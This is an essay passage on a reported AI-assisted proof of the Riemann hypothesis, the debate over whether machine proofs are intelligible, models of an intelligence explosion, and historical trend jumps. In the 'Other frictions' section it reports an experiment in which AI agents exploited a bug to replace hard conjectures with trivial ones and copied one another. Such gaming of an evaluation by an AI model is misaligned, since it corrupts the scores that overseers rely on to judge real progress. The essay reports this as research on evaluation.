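The idea comes from a simpler version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers, that mathematicians solved decades ago. One method, by Sergei Stepanov, sets an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation can have. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero many times over at every solution, as *x*³ does three times over at 0. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

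Alpöge wanted to do something similar with the primes, but repeated zeros depend on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Ideas from a toy version of the problem led him and Claude to theta lifts, an established technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Chaining these lifts could imitate repeated zeros. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expected that length to astonish other mathematicians. The proof uses chains of about √*x* lifts to handle primes up to about *x*, or about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion.

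Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the rest into steps that are much easier to follow. The chains and other tools from modern number theory limit how far a certain sum over the primes can stray in one direction. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would eventually push the sum past that limit, so there are none. Any relevant zero to the left would have a mirror image to the right, so there are none to the left either.

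Checking all this took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several separately written programs then checked the steps, and two of these programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

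*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But Alpöge had chosen the direction, and he had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. Torres contrasts this with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what an expert and a machine can do together, but weaker evidence of what the machine could have done alone.

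### Tao's forecast

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls an October podcast on which Tao said the problem was out of reach of current AI. Tao thought humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks after the podcast. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 a week before it appeared.

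Yudkowsky also makes the good point that this was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. That makes it much harder to believe that AI solved it only because it happened to suit AI, which was a reasonable suspicion about the famous problems solved earlier.

Tao had been more careful in March, when he thought such a problem would probably take either a new kind of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had linked before. As far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed a new link but not a new kind of mathematics. So Tao may have correctly judged what the problem required but underestimated AI's ability to find it.

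### A human proof on the same day

For a few hours, it looked as though there might be a human proof to compare with the machine's. On 20 November the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo that used no AI. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been examining it for months and that it looked good so far.

Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Around ninety people and their coding agents then translated its 940 pages into Lean. They found that 293 statements were false as printed and that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, according to McBurnett. The false statements might be repairable, but the second problem is much more serious because an argument that assumes something equivalent to its conclusion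 proves nothing. As of late November, the only known proof is the one Alpöge found with Claude.

### Counting the fields a proof draws on

Mathematicians had often remarked that AI proofs range over more areas of mathematics than human proofs. Zador tried to measure this. With Claude's help, he grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and compared five proofs that exist in Lean. AI found two of them, the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Humans found the other three, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

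A Lean proof consists of many small results in separate files. Zador assigned each file to a field based on its name and the names of the results in it, then calculated two numbers. The first is the effective number of fields, which is 1 if every result lies in one field and 12 if the results are spread evenly over 12. The second is the share of links that join different fields, where a link is one result using another. The Riemann proof scored highest on both, with an effective number of 12 fields and 29% of its links joining different fields.

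Zador acknowledges the weaknesses. He isn't a mathematician, software did all the sorting based on names and text, and the sorting was rougher for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes than for the other three. The sample is also very small, with only five proofs of theorems on different subjects. The Riemann hypothesis touches many parts of number theory, so a human proof of it might also have scored high. And a proof of 17 million lines could contain many detours. Running the same analysis on a much shorter version would show whether the breadth is essential or only a result of the route Claude took.

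A deeper limit is that the 35 fields come from existing papers, so if a proof had created an entirely new field, the method would have classified the proof under an old one. The atlas can therefore show that a proof involves a lot of recombination, but not that it involves nothing else.

Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute force Deep Blue used to win at chess, since a proof is a path through a vast tree of possible arguments. The comparison is a little misleading, because no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of those arguments. Claude must have been very good at judging which paths were worth following, and that judgement is much of what people mean by mathematical talent.

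### Does the August verdict still hold?

AI models can now sustain a long argument, whatever else they may lack. In May, Castelvecchi reported that they could produce proofs of three or four pages at most, and a Google DeepMind researcher said they could not yet manage a hundred pages. Six months later, written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A lack of attention from suitable experts doesn't explain why people hadn't proved the Riemann hypothesis either. That explanation is plausible for the unit distance problem, because the experts in the right subject were working on other things. But generations of the best number theorists knew about the Riemann hypothesis, and many tried to prove it with the same theories that Claude used. If all the pieces of the proof were already available, people who were looking for a proof failed to put them together.

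The claim that AI has built no deep new theory has held up so far. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao had a similar first impression. People built that theory, so on Boden's scale the proof looks like a very ambitious combination of existing ideas, with no obvious change of framework.

It is too early to be sure, though, because nobody yet understands the whole proof. A chain of a million theta lifts might be an interesting object in its own right. If other mathematicians use such chains to prove things they couldn't prove before, the proof would pass Gangloff's test for a new concept.

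People who say that machines "only" recombine existing ideas usually mean that machines won't get far beyond what we could have done without them. That no longer follows, because in 2026 combining existing theories was enough to settle the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### Too deep for us, or only too long?

McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The Riemann proof would be the first known example of a machine passing the test of comprehension if no human could ever grasp the reason, but it would be much more ordinary if the reason is merely buried in 17 million lines.

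A person reading the proof at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about eight years to finish. One of the independent checking programs checked it in 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). That difference alone would explain why nobody understood the proof on the day it came out.

Later work also suggests that the main problem is the proof's length. McBurnett lists what had been done by the end of November, nearly all of it with AI's help. A group at Anthropic rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, which someone could read in under two months at the same pace. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page explanation and then a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University wrote a 73-page account that lists exactly which steps are still taken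 on trust. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to a more general form of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the extension still depends on three published theorems.

On 1 December, eleven days after the announcement, the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk to hundreds of mathematicians in a crowded Cambridge lecture theatre, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes.

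None of this amounts to full understanding. AI wrote most of these explanations under human direction, and a person can direct an explanation without following all of it. But a proof that was truly beyond us would presumably stay long however hard people worked on it, and summaries would leave out whatever made it work. This proof became 58 times shorter within days, and its outline now fits into 45 pages. There is no sign yet of the cognitive closure that McGinn described.

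The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, is a human precedent for proofs that are too long for anyone to read. It took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and more than 10,000 pages. Very few people have ever understood all of it, but nobody thinks the ideas are beyond human minds. However, somebody understood each part when it was written, whereas the Riemann proof was written before anyone understood it.

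### Is an answer a solution?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think this reversal matters a great deal. *After Math* (2026) distinguishes a *logical* proof, which is a valid chain of steps that a machine can check, from an *intelligible* proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. The two used to come together, because no mathematician could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping the ideas that made the theorem true. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede say that such a proof gives us only an answer, like the "42" that a computer gives to the ultimate question in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and that a real solution must be both correct and intelligible.

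They applied the same argument to the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, adding that proofs have a special status because anyone can, in principle, check one personally without trusting anybody. With 17 million lines of code, people have to trust the software.

The distinction is a good one, but "empty" seems too strong. De Toffoli and Duede point out that an intelligible argument can also fail, by conveying a grand idea without establishing that it is true. Masullo's recent draft, for example, was readable and experts found it promising, but it turned out to prove nothing. Certainty is worth having, and it also helps people find the explanation, since they know they aren't wasting their time on a false statement. The Riemann proof also became noticeably more intelligible within ten days, so it seems that a proof can become intelligible after it appears.

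The Clay Mathematics Institute now has to take a position on this in practice. It has long said that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize for the proof, because it wrote the rules before anyone had to think about AI.

### Understanding as the goal

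In his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao argued that solving problems has long served as a proxy for the other goals of mathematics, including understanding. For most of history, someone who solved a hard problem also tended to invent a technique, train students in it and attract other people to the subject, so counting solved problems was a reasonable measure of progress. An AI company can now pursue the solution and skip everything else. Tao describes a pipeline in which mathematicians find a proof, verify it, explain it, digest it, and work it into the textbooks in its most natural form. If AI speeds up only the first stages, correct proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can absorb them. He suggests that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear expert-level talk about it, and he regards a proof that no human can explain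 as incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

He also warns that an explanation can be too smooth. When people write up a proof, they tend to reveal which parts they found difficult, through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. AI often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the interesting ones, and a very polished AI text may make every step look equally easy. In October, *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposed an experiment in using AI to explore a problem about primes in a way that adds to human understanding instead of replacing it.

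A new kind of intelligence wouldn't have to share these goals. It might do well with proofs that no person understood. Tao's lecture is mainly about what mathematics is for, but one of his observations bears on what machines can do. The theories that AI draws on exist because people spent centuries simplifying their first clumsy proofs, finding the right definitions and writing textbooks, and Tao says the output of that process is the training data for these systems. On this account, the AI systems of 2026 found new ways to use theories that people had already developed.

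If so, asking AI to do the simplifying as well would be a better test than giving it another famous problem. McBurnett reports that Alpöge thinks the main lesson of the proof is that we still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that the current setup is wrong. Cutting 17 million lines to 300,000 was a start, but most of that reduction could be tidying up. If a machine found a definition that made the Riemann hypothesis provable in fifty pages, and mathematicians then used that definition for other problems, it would have built the kind of theory that Schneier and his co-author couldn't find in August.

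## Why might capabilities surge after the human level, and why might they not?

People, with growing help from AI, built the systems that proved the theorems of 2026. Many researchers expect progress to speed up enormously once AI can build such systems by itself. Others expect a surge because one discovery might improve many abilities at once.

### Machines that design machines

In 1965, I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a surge. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than we can. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that Good assumes the process can repeat, with each machine building a more capable successor.

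Good's premises don't guarantee that the gains stay large. Suppose the first machine is 10 points above the best human on some scale, its successor adds 5 points, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines would keep improving forever, but they would never be more than 20 points above the best human.

### A missing ingredient

Yudkowsky thinks a few insights about how to build minds could turn a mediocre system into one that is good at nearly everything, as he believes happened in human evolution. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called such a moment a "sharp left turn". Soares expects that training will at some point give a system skills that carry over to many fields at once. The skills that helped our ancestors make tools and outwit each other later turned out to work for physics too. (His main worry was that good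 behaviour learned in training would not carry over as well.)

This argument doesn't need AI to do any AI research. The surge could happen within a single training run.

### Millions of researchers

A surge might not need any new insight either, if AI matched good human researchers and could be run in many copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many such researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands.

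The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. Copies of an AI also tend to make the same mistakes, so they would do the work of far fewer independent researchers. But cutting the lowest estimate by 99% would still leave 20,000 researchers.

Chan and colleagues also ask what would happen if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers. Progress would probably slow dramatically, which suggests but doesn't establish that adding researchers would speed it up. A restaurant with ten cooks would struggle if nine left, but its kitchen wouldn't have room for 90 more.

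### A simple growth model

A short equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dA/dt = A^r

*A* is the research ability of AI, *t* is time in years, and dA/dt is how fast *A* is growing. The number *r* is the return to research ability. When *A* doubles, the speed of progress is multiplied by 2^r. If *A* starts at 1, three values of *r* give very different results:

| r | A after one year | A after two years |
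| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | no finite value |

With *r* = 0.5, ability keeps growing without limit, but the growth rate falls from 100% a year at the start to 50% a year when *A* reaches 4. With *r* = 1, the growth rate stays the same, so growth is exponential. With *r* = 1.5, the growth rate keeps rising, and *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)², which passes every finite number before two years are up.

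Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to become literally infinite, since something would stop it first. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad describes a 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The model had fitted the past quite well, but population growth then slowed.

Some measures can also go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. An AI that gets 99% of tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails about once in 1,000. An AI that never failed would have an infinite average time between failures, even if it did only routine office work.

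### Estimating the returns

Economists build the equation from two separate effects:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

*E* is research effort. The number λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and effort grows in proportion to *A*, the two terms combine to give *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β.

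Most studies instead report the ratio λ/β, which is also labeled *r*. It measures how many times AI software doubles in quality when total research effort doubles. This ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent is, but the two can differ considerably. For example, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25 give a ratio of 2 but an exponent of only 1.25.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the ratio in 2025 to ask whether automated research would cause an intelligence explosion through better software, without more chips. Ho and Whitfill estimated it the same year in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* by comparing the growth in published papers with the improvement in algorithms. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one to 0.38.

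Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, used the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give an exponent of 1.39. Each doubling of *A* then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the model, infinitely many more doublings would follow in less than two months, so the model stops being realistic at around that point.

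A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, when duplicated work should make it less than double. If λ and β were both half as large, their ratio would be the same, but the tenfold speedup would take about 32 months. So even with an accurate estimate of the ratio, we wouldn't know how fast a surge would be.

Ho and Whitfill's second method used data on OpenAI's staff and computing. They put annual growth rates at 1.3 for spending on computing, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for the efficiency of AI software. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort, the ratio is 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96, which is just too low for an explosion.

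Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard model treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. This implies that enough first-year students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, or how much research a computer does on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. An explosion needs both, because with efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still require people would limit progress, and with capability gains alone, the same computers would have to cover more and more tasks.

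Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the returns on capability and 1.07 for the returns on efficiency, and both have wide intervals that extend below 1. An explosion happened in 49% of the simulations, ranging from none of those in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress to 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Better data on efficiency would therefore improve the model's forecast more than better data on any other input.

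### Can thinking replace experiments?

These estimates mostly assume that more thinking leads to more research. But AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, and a surge in software wouldn't supply more computers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends heavily on how easily extra thinking can substitute for experiments. If it substitutes well enough, an explosion is at least possible. If it doesn't, total research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require progress to speed up further progress so much that a fixed number of human researchers could also have caused one.

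Ho and Whitfill consider a case in between, in which more thinking always helps, but each addition helps less unless computing also grows. This assumption cuts their estimated returns by two-thirds, to between about 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low for an intelligence explosion.

According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. But the value of some improvements becomes clear only at full scale.

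### Many small pieces

Yudkowsky debated the missing ingredient with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find the key insights and build a machine that soon far surpassed the rest of the world. Hanson thought ability consists of many small pieces, such as facts, tools and tricks, that each help with a few tasks. If so, no single discovery would improve everything, and no firm would get very far ahead, because many firms would contribute pieces and copy them from each other.

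In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, and within three days it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design can replace much accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is a very narrow task.

Language models partly support each view. A single general recipe produced systems that can write, program and prove theorems, which is surprising if Hanson is right. But these systems learned a vast number of small pieces from human writing, and several companies have models of similar ability. Genewein and colleagues also report that algorithms have become more efficient mainly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

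The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one of those few breakthroughs. Chan and colleagues note that it brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when they use little. A discovery could therefore look minor in a small test and turn out to be very important at full scale, so a missing ingredient might take people by surprise.

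### Weaker versions come first

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Paul Christiano argued that people will probably build an AI that is mediocre at research, then a good one, before they build a superb one. The weaker versions would speed up research, so the superb one would arrive in a world that was already changing quickly.

Christiano's slow takeoff would still be dramatic. He defines it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

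Yudkowsky usually replies that a small change can have a sudden effect, as in a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces an average of 0.99 more, a single neutron starts a chain of about 100 and the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.01, the reaction grows until something stops it. AI research might change just as abruptly when *r* passes 1.

But a reactor changes quickly because each generation of neutrons takes a tiny fraction of a second. In the growth model, *r* passing 1 makes little difference at first. With *r* = 1.05, ability has to double 20 times, to about a million times its starting level, before the growth rate doubles, compared with only two doublings when *r* = 1.5. So a sudden surge requires *r* to rise well above 1 quickly.

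Capabilities could surge when AI takes over the last tasks that need people. By Amdahl's law, if people still do 1% of the work at their usual pace, the overall speedup can't exceed 100 times. That limit disappears when AI takes over the remaining 1%. Christiano could answer that this change would be gradual too, since the limit would have been 10 times when people still did 10% of the work.

### Does intelligence depend on its situation?

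In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet argued that no mind is intelligent in isolation. He thought that a brain needs a suitable body, environment and culture, and that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. He also argued that most human abilities come from civilisation, so improving one brain wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion. He added that people with extremely high IQs don't usually achieve correspondingly extraordinary things.

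In *Quickies*, a blog post from that December, Aaronson answered the last point by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. He found some of Chollet's criticisms valuable, but said that nothing in the essay came close to a proof of impossibility that computer scientists would accept. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as that of Ray Kurzweil, who is known for predicting the singularity.

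Chollet's main point seems right, and this reply doesn't refute it. But a population of AI researchers could improve its own tools, data and ways of working together, so its situation would improve along with its members. Chollet answered that civilisation already improves itself in this way, yet science advances at a roughly steady pace despite far more people working on it.

### Ideas get harder to find

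Thorstad makes a similar argument in more detail. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research in today's money led to more than 40 new approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and only a huge increase in people and money kept chips improving at the same rate.

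Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are much easier to add than human ones. A company could run about 20 times as many within hours by taking computers away from other work. Even if it didn't reassign any computers, it could run 18 times as many at the same cost in a little over a year if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

The chip figures are less discouraging than they seem. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled more than 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, for returns of about 5. If chips could have done the research themselves, their improvement would have supplied the extra effort many times over. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985. If the first doubling takes two years, the machines doing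 the research then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months. All the doublings together take four years.

Chip research also used more equipment and money, which faster thinking wouldn't provide, so 5 is too high an estimate of the returns for a surge in software alone. But capabilities could surge even if ideas get much harder to find. Thorstad's evidence is a reason to measure the returns, but it can't alone settle whether a surge would happen.

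His more serious objection is that the growth has to last. Some advocates expect machines to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This would require the returns to stay high while ability grew by many orders of magnitude. Chan and colleagues accept that the returns must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how far ability could rise before then.

### What if intelligence gets harder to build?

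Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes an older argument by Ramez Naam, who doubts that a million agents would create superintelligence. Naam thought that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to design. If the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. This figure assumes that twice the intelligence does twice the work. Twice the work is then enough to design a mind with √2, or about 1.41, units of intelligence, which is about 70% of the first AI's 2 units.

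This example mistakenly assumes that a mind of intelligence 1 can only build its equal, even though the human team has just built something twice as intelligent as itself. Naam's follow-up corrects this by starting with a mind of intelligence 1 that can build one of intelligence 2. There is still no explosion, because the next machines have intelligence 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and none ever reaches 4.

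The ceiling at 4 appears because each machine has the same amount of time and starts from scratch. If each could build on its predecessors' research, intelligence would rise at a steady rate with no ceiling, but it still wouldn't surge. On the scale used in the published estimates, Naam's assumption means returns of 0.5, which is far below Ho and Whitfill's first estimates but about the same as those they reached after allowing for limited computing.

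Gwern mostly disputes a broader claim, that AI will never be much better than people because many important problems are hard for any computer. The theorems behind this claim usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, but a good approximation is often enough. For the travelling salesman problem with 1,904,711 cities, researchers found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. An AI can also use more computers or change the problem into an easier one, and a small advantage can be worth a lot if it compounds. These are good reasons to think AI could be very powerful, but they don't show that each improvement to AI would make the next one easier.

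### Other frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow progress beyond the human level, and what might overcome each one.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Good training data runs out | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
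| Today's methods | Large neural networks may not be enough | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | The easy improvements go first | More and better artificial researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI may be unable to form new concepts from raw experience | Learning by interacting with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can grade superhuman work quickly and reliably | Tests that AI helps to create |
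| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

Evaluation may be the hardest of these to overcome, because a machine that improves itself needs a way to tell whether it has improved. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others did the same. Some objected and eventually organised a boycott. If developers had trained the next generation of agents on those scores, it might have learned to cheat instead of doing mathematics.

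Ord adds another limit, the time it takes to go from one AI system to a better one, which he calls the generation time. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, ability can't become infinite in finite time, however much each generation adds. If improvements in the model with *r* = 1.5 arrive only every six months, ability reaches about 2.4 after one year and 8.8 after two, instead of 4 and infinity.

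Ord thinks one plausible path is a surge in which progress reaches a maximum rate. Progress would speed up as machines took over the research and shortened each generation. It would then settle at a new rate, much faster than today's, and finally level off as the possible improvements ran out.

### A surge without a new kind of mind

Most of these models describe the number of AI researchers more than how they think. Ord says that if *A* measures efficiency, the result should be called a labour explosion, because AI gets cheaper and more copies can work. Each copy could still think exactly as before. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

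A surge driven by copies of a good researcher would be compatible with the recombination view. Research output could grow a thousandfold in a few years even if every result combined existing ideas in a way people could follow. The abstraction barrier might lead to this kind of surge, since speed and memory could increase rapidly while researchers developed new concepts only as fast as experiments could test them.

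A new kind of intelligence could also arrive slowly. Suppose machines began to have ideas no human could grasp once their research ability reached 100 times its starting level. In the growth model, that would take 1.8 years with *r* = 1.5, 4.6 years with *r* = 1, and 18 years with *r* = 0.5.

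## Do measured trends show sudden jumps?

A capability surge should be visible in measurements. If one advance equals many years of earlier progress, the trend should jump, and if AI begins to speed up its own development, the trend should become steeper. Researchers have looked for both patterns in the history of other technologies and in AI test scores. In nearly every case, the answer depends heavily on what they measure.

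### Jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts (2019) asked people for examples of technologies that had improved abruptly and collected about ninety suggestions. For each trend they studied, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented. For example, if the length of the world's longest bridge had been growing by 5 metres a year, a new bridge 500 metres longer than the record would represent 100 years of progress. If a trend doubles every ten years, an eightfold jump represents 30 years.

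The survey eventually covered 37 trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly added more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, and another five that each added between ten and a hundred years' worth. The ten include the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons. The magazine *Discover* put the jump from nuclear weapons at about 6,000 years of progress.

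Some of these jumps came from a new physical principle. A chemical explosive releases energy by rearranging atoms, whereas a nuclear weapon splits their nuclei, which releases millions of times as much energy per kilogram. The telegraph was much faster than a ship because it only had to send a signal across the ocean. Other jumps needed no new principle, only someone willing to pay for a much larger project. The George Washington Bridge had nearly twice the span of the previous record holder, and the *Great Eastern* was several times the size of any earlier ship. AI could jump in either way, through a new method or because a company spent far more than anyone else on one training run.

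Some famous breakthroughs caused no jump. AI Impacts found that penicillin did not cut American syphilis deaths by as much as ten years of progress at the earlier rate would have. A breakthrough may also cause a jump on one measure but not another. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but the first ones were so expensive that they did not clearly make explosive power cheaper.

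The survey found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but people had suggested many of these trends because they seemed abrupt. AI Impacts (2015) warns that the survey therefore can't show how often technologies in general make such jumps. The true rate is presumably lower. The survey does show that large jumps happen, but it gives little reason to expect one in AI without a more specific argument.

### How wide is the human range?

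Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a scale of intelligence should start with a mouse and continue far beyond any human. People usually imagine a dull person near the bottom of the scale and Einstein near the top. On Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scale, the two are almost in the same place because they have nearly the same brain, and both are far above a chimpanzee.

If AI moved along this scale at a constant speed, it would spend decades below the human range, then pass from the dullest person to Einstein in perhaps a few months. This steady progress would look like a surge to people watching.

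AI Impacts tested for sudden jumps by measuring how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. In chess, that range ran from an Elo rating of about 800 for beginners to 2,882, the highest human rating ever recorded (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). AI Impacts also measured the time for Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), draughts and recognising objects in photographs, and Korzekwa (2020) measured it for the video game StarCraft.

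| Task | Time to cross the human range |
| --- | --- |
| Chess | about 49 years |
| Go | more than 30 years |
| English draughts | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | about 21 years |
| Classifying images | 3 years, from an untrained to a trained person |

Chess programs reached the level of a human beginner almost as soon as they could play. Their ratings then rose by an average of about 42 points a year for half a century, passing those of the best humans without a sudden jump.

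This is good evidence against the simplest version of the picture. People with very similar brains can differ greatly in what they can do. But much of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from practice, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were thinking of differences in ability. A fairer test would compare people who had all trained equally hard. If their ratings ranged from 2,000 to 2,850, a program gaining 42 points a year would need about 20 years to pass them all, which is still slow but much faster than 49 years.

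The bigger problem is that these programs were very different from today's systems. Small teams wrote most of them by hand, each for a single game, and the programs improved largely because computers did. General-purpose models have crossed some ranges of human ability much faster. In 2021 the best language models still failed many word problems written for schoolchildren, and five years later one helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In forecasting, AI went from far behind the professionals to nearly tied with them in about a year.

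The time AI takes to cross the human range on a task depends on how much people's skill at it varies and how fast AI is improving at it. AI also crosses the range in different years for different tasks, so there is unlikely to be a single moment when it surpasses humans.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Language models provide another reason to expect jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, on arithmetic tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, then did much better once they reached about 13 billion connections. Dozens of other tasks followed a similar pattern.

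If abilities can appear this suddenly, a company might train a slightly larger model and find that it can do something dangerous or revolutionary that no earlier model came close to.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump usually comes from how the tests are scored. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer takes ten steps that must all be correct, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting it right is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

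| Accuracy per step | Chance of a correct ten-step answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

As the model's accuracy on each step rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its test score hardly changes, but from 0.8 to 0.99 the score jumps from 11% to 90%. The model has been getting steadily better at each step, but someone who sees only the test scores might conclude that it has suddenly learned to reason.

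Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-3 partial credit in arithmetic, based on how close its answer was to the right one. Most of the sudden jump became a smooth climb. In a large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring rules, one for multiple choice and one that required an exact match. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

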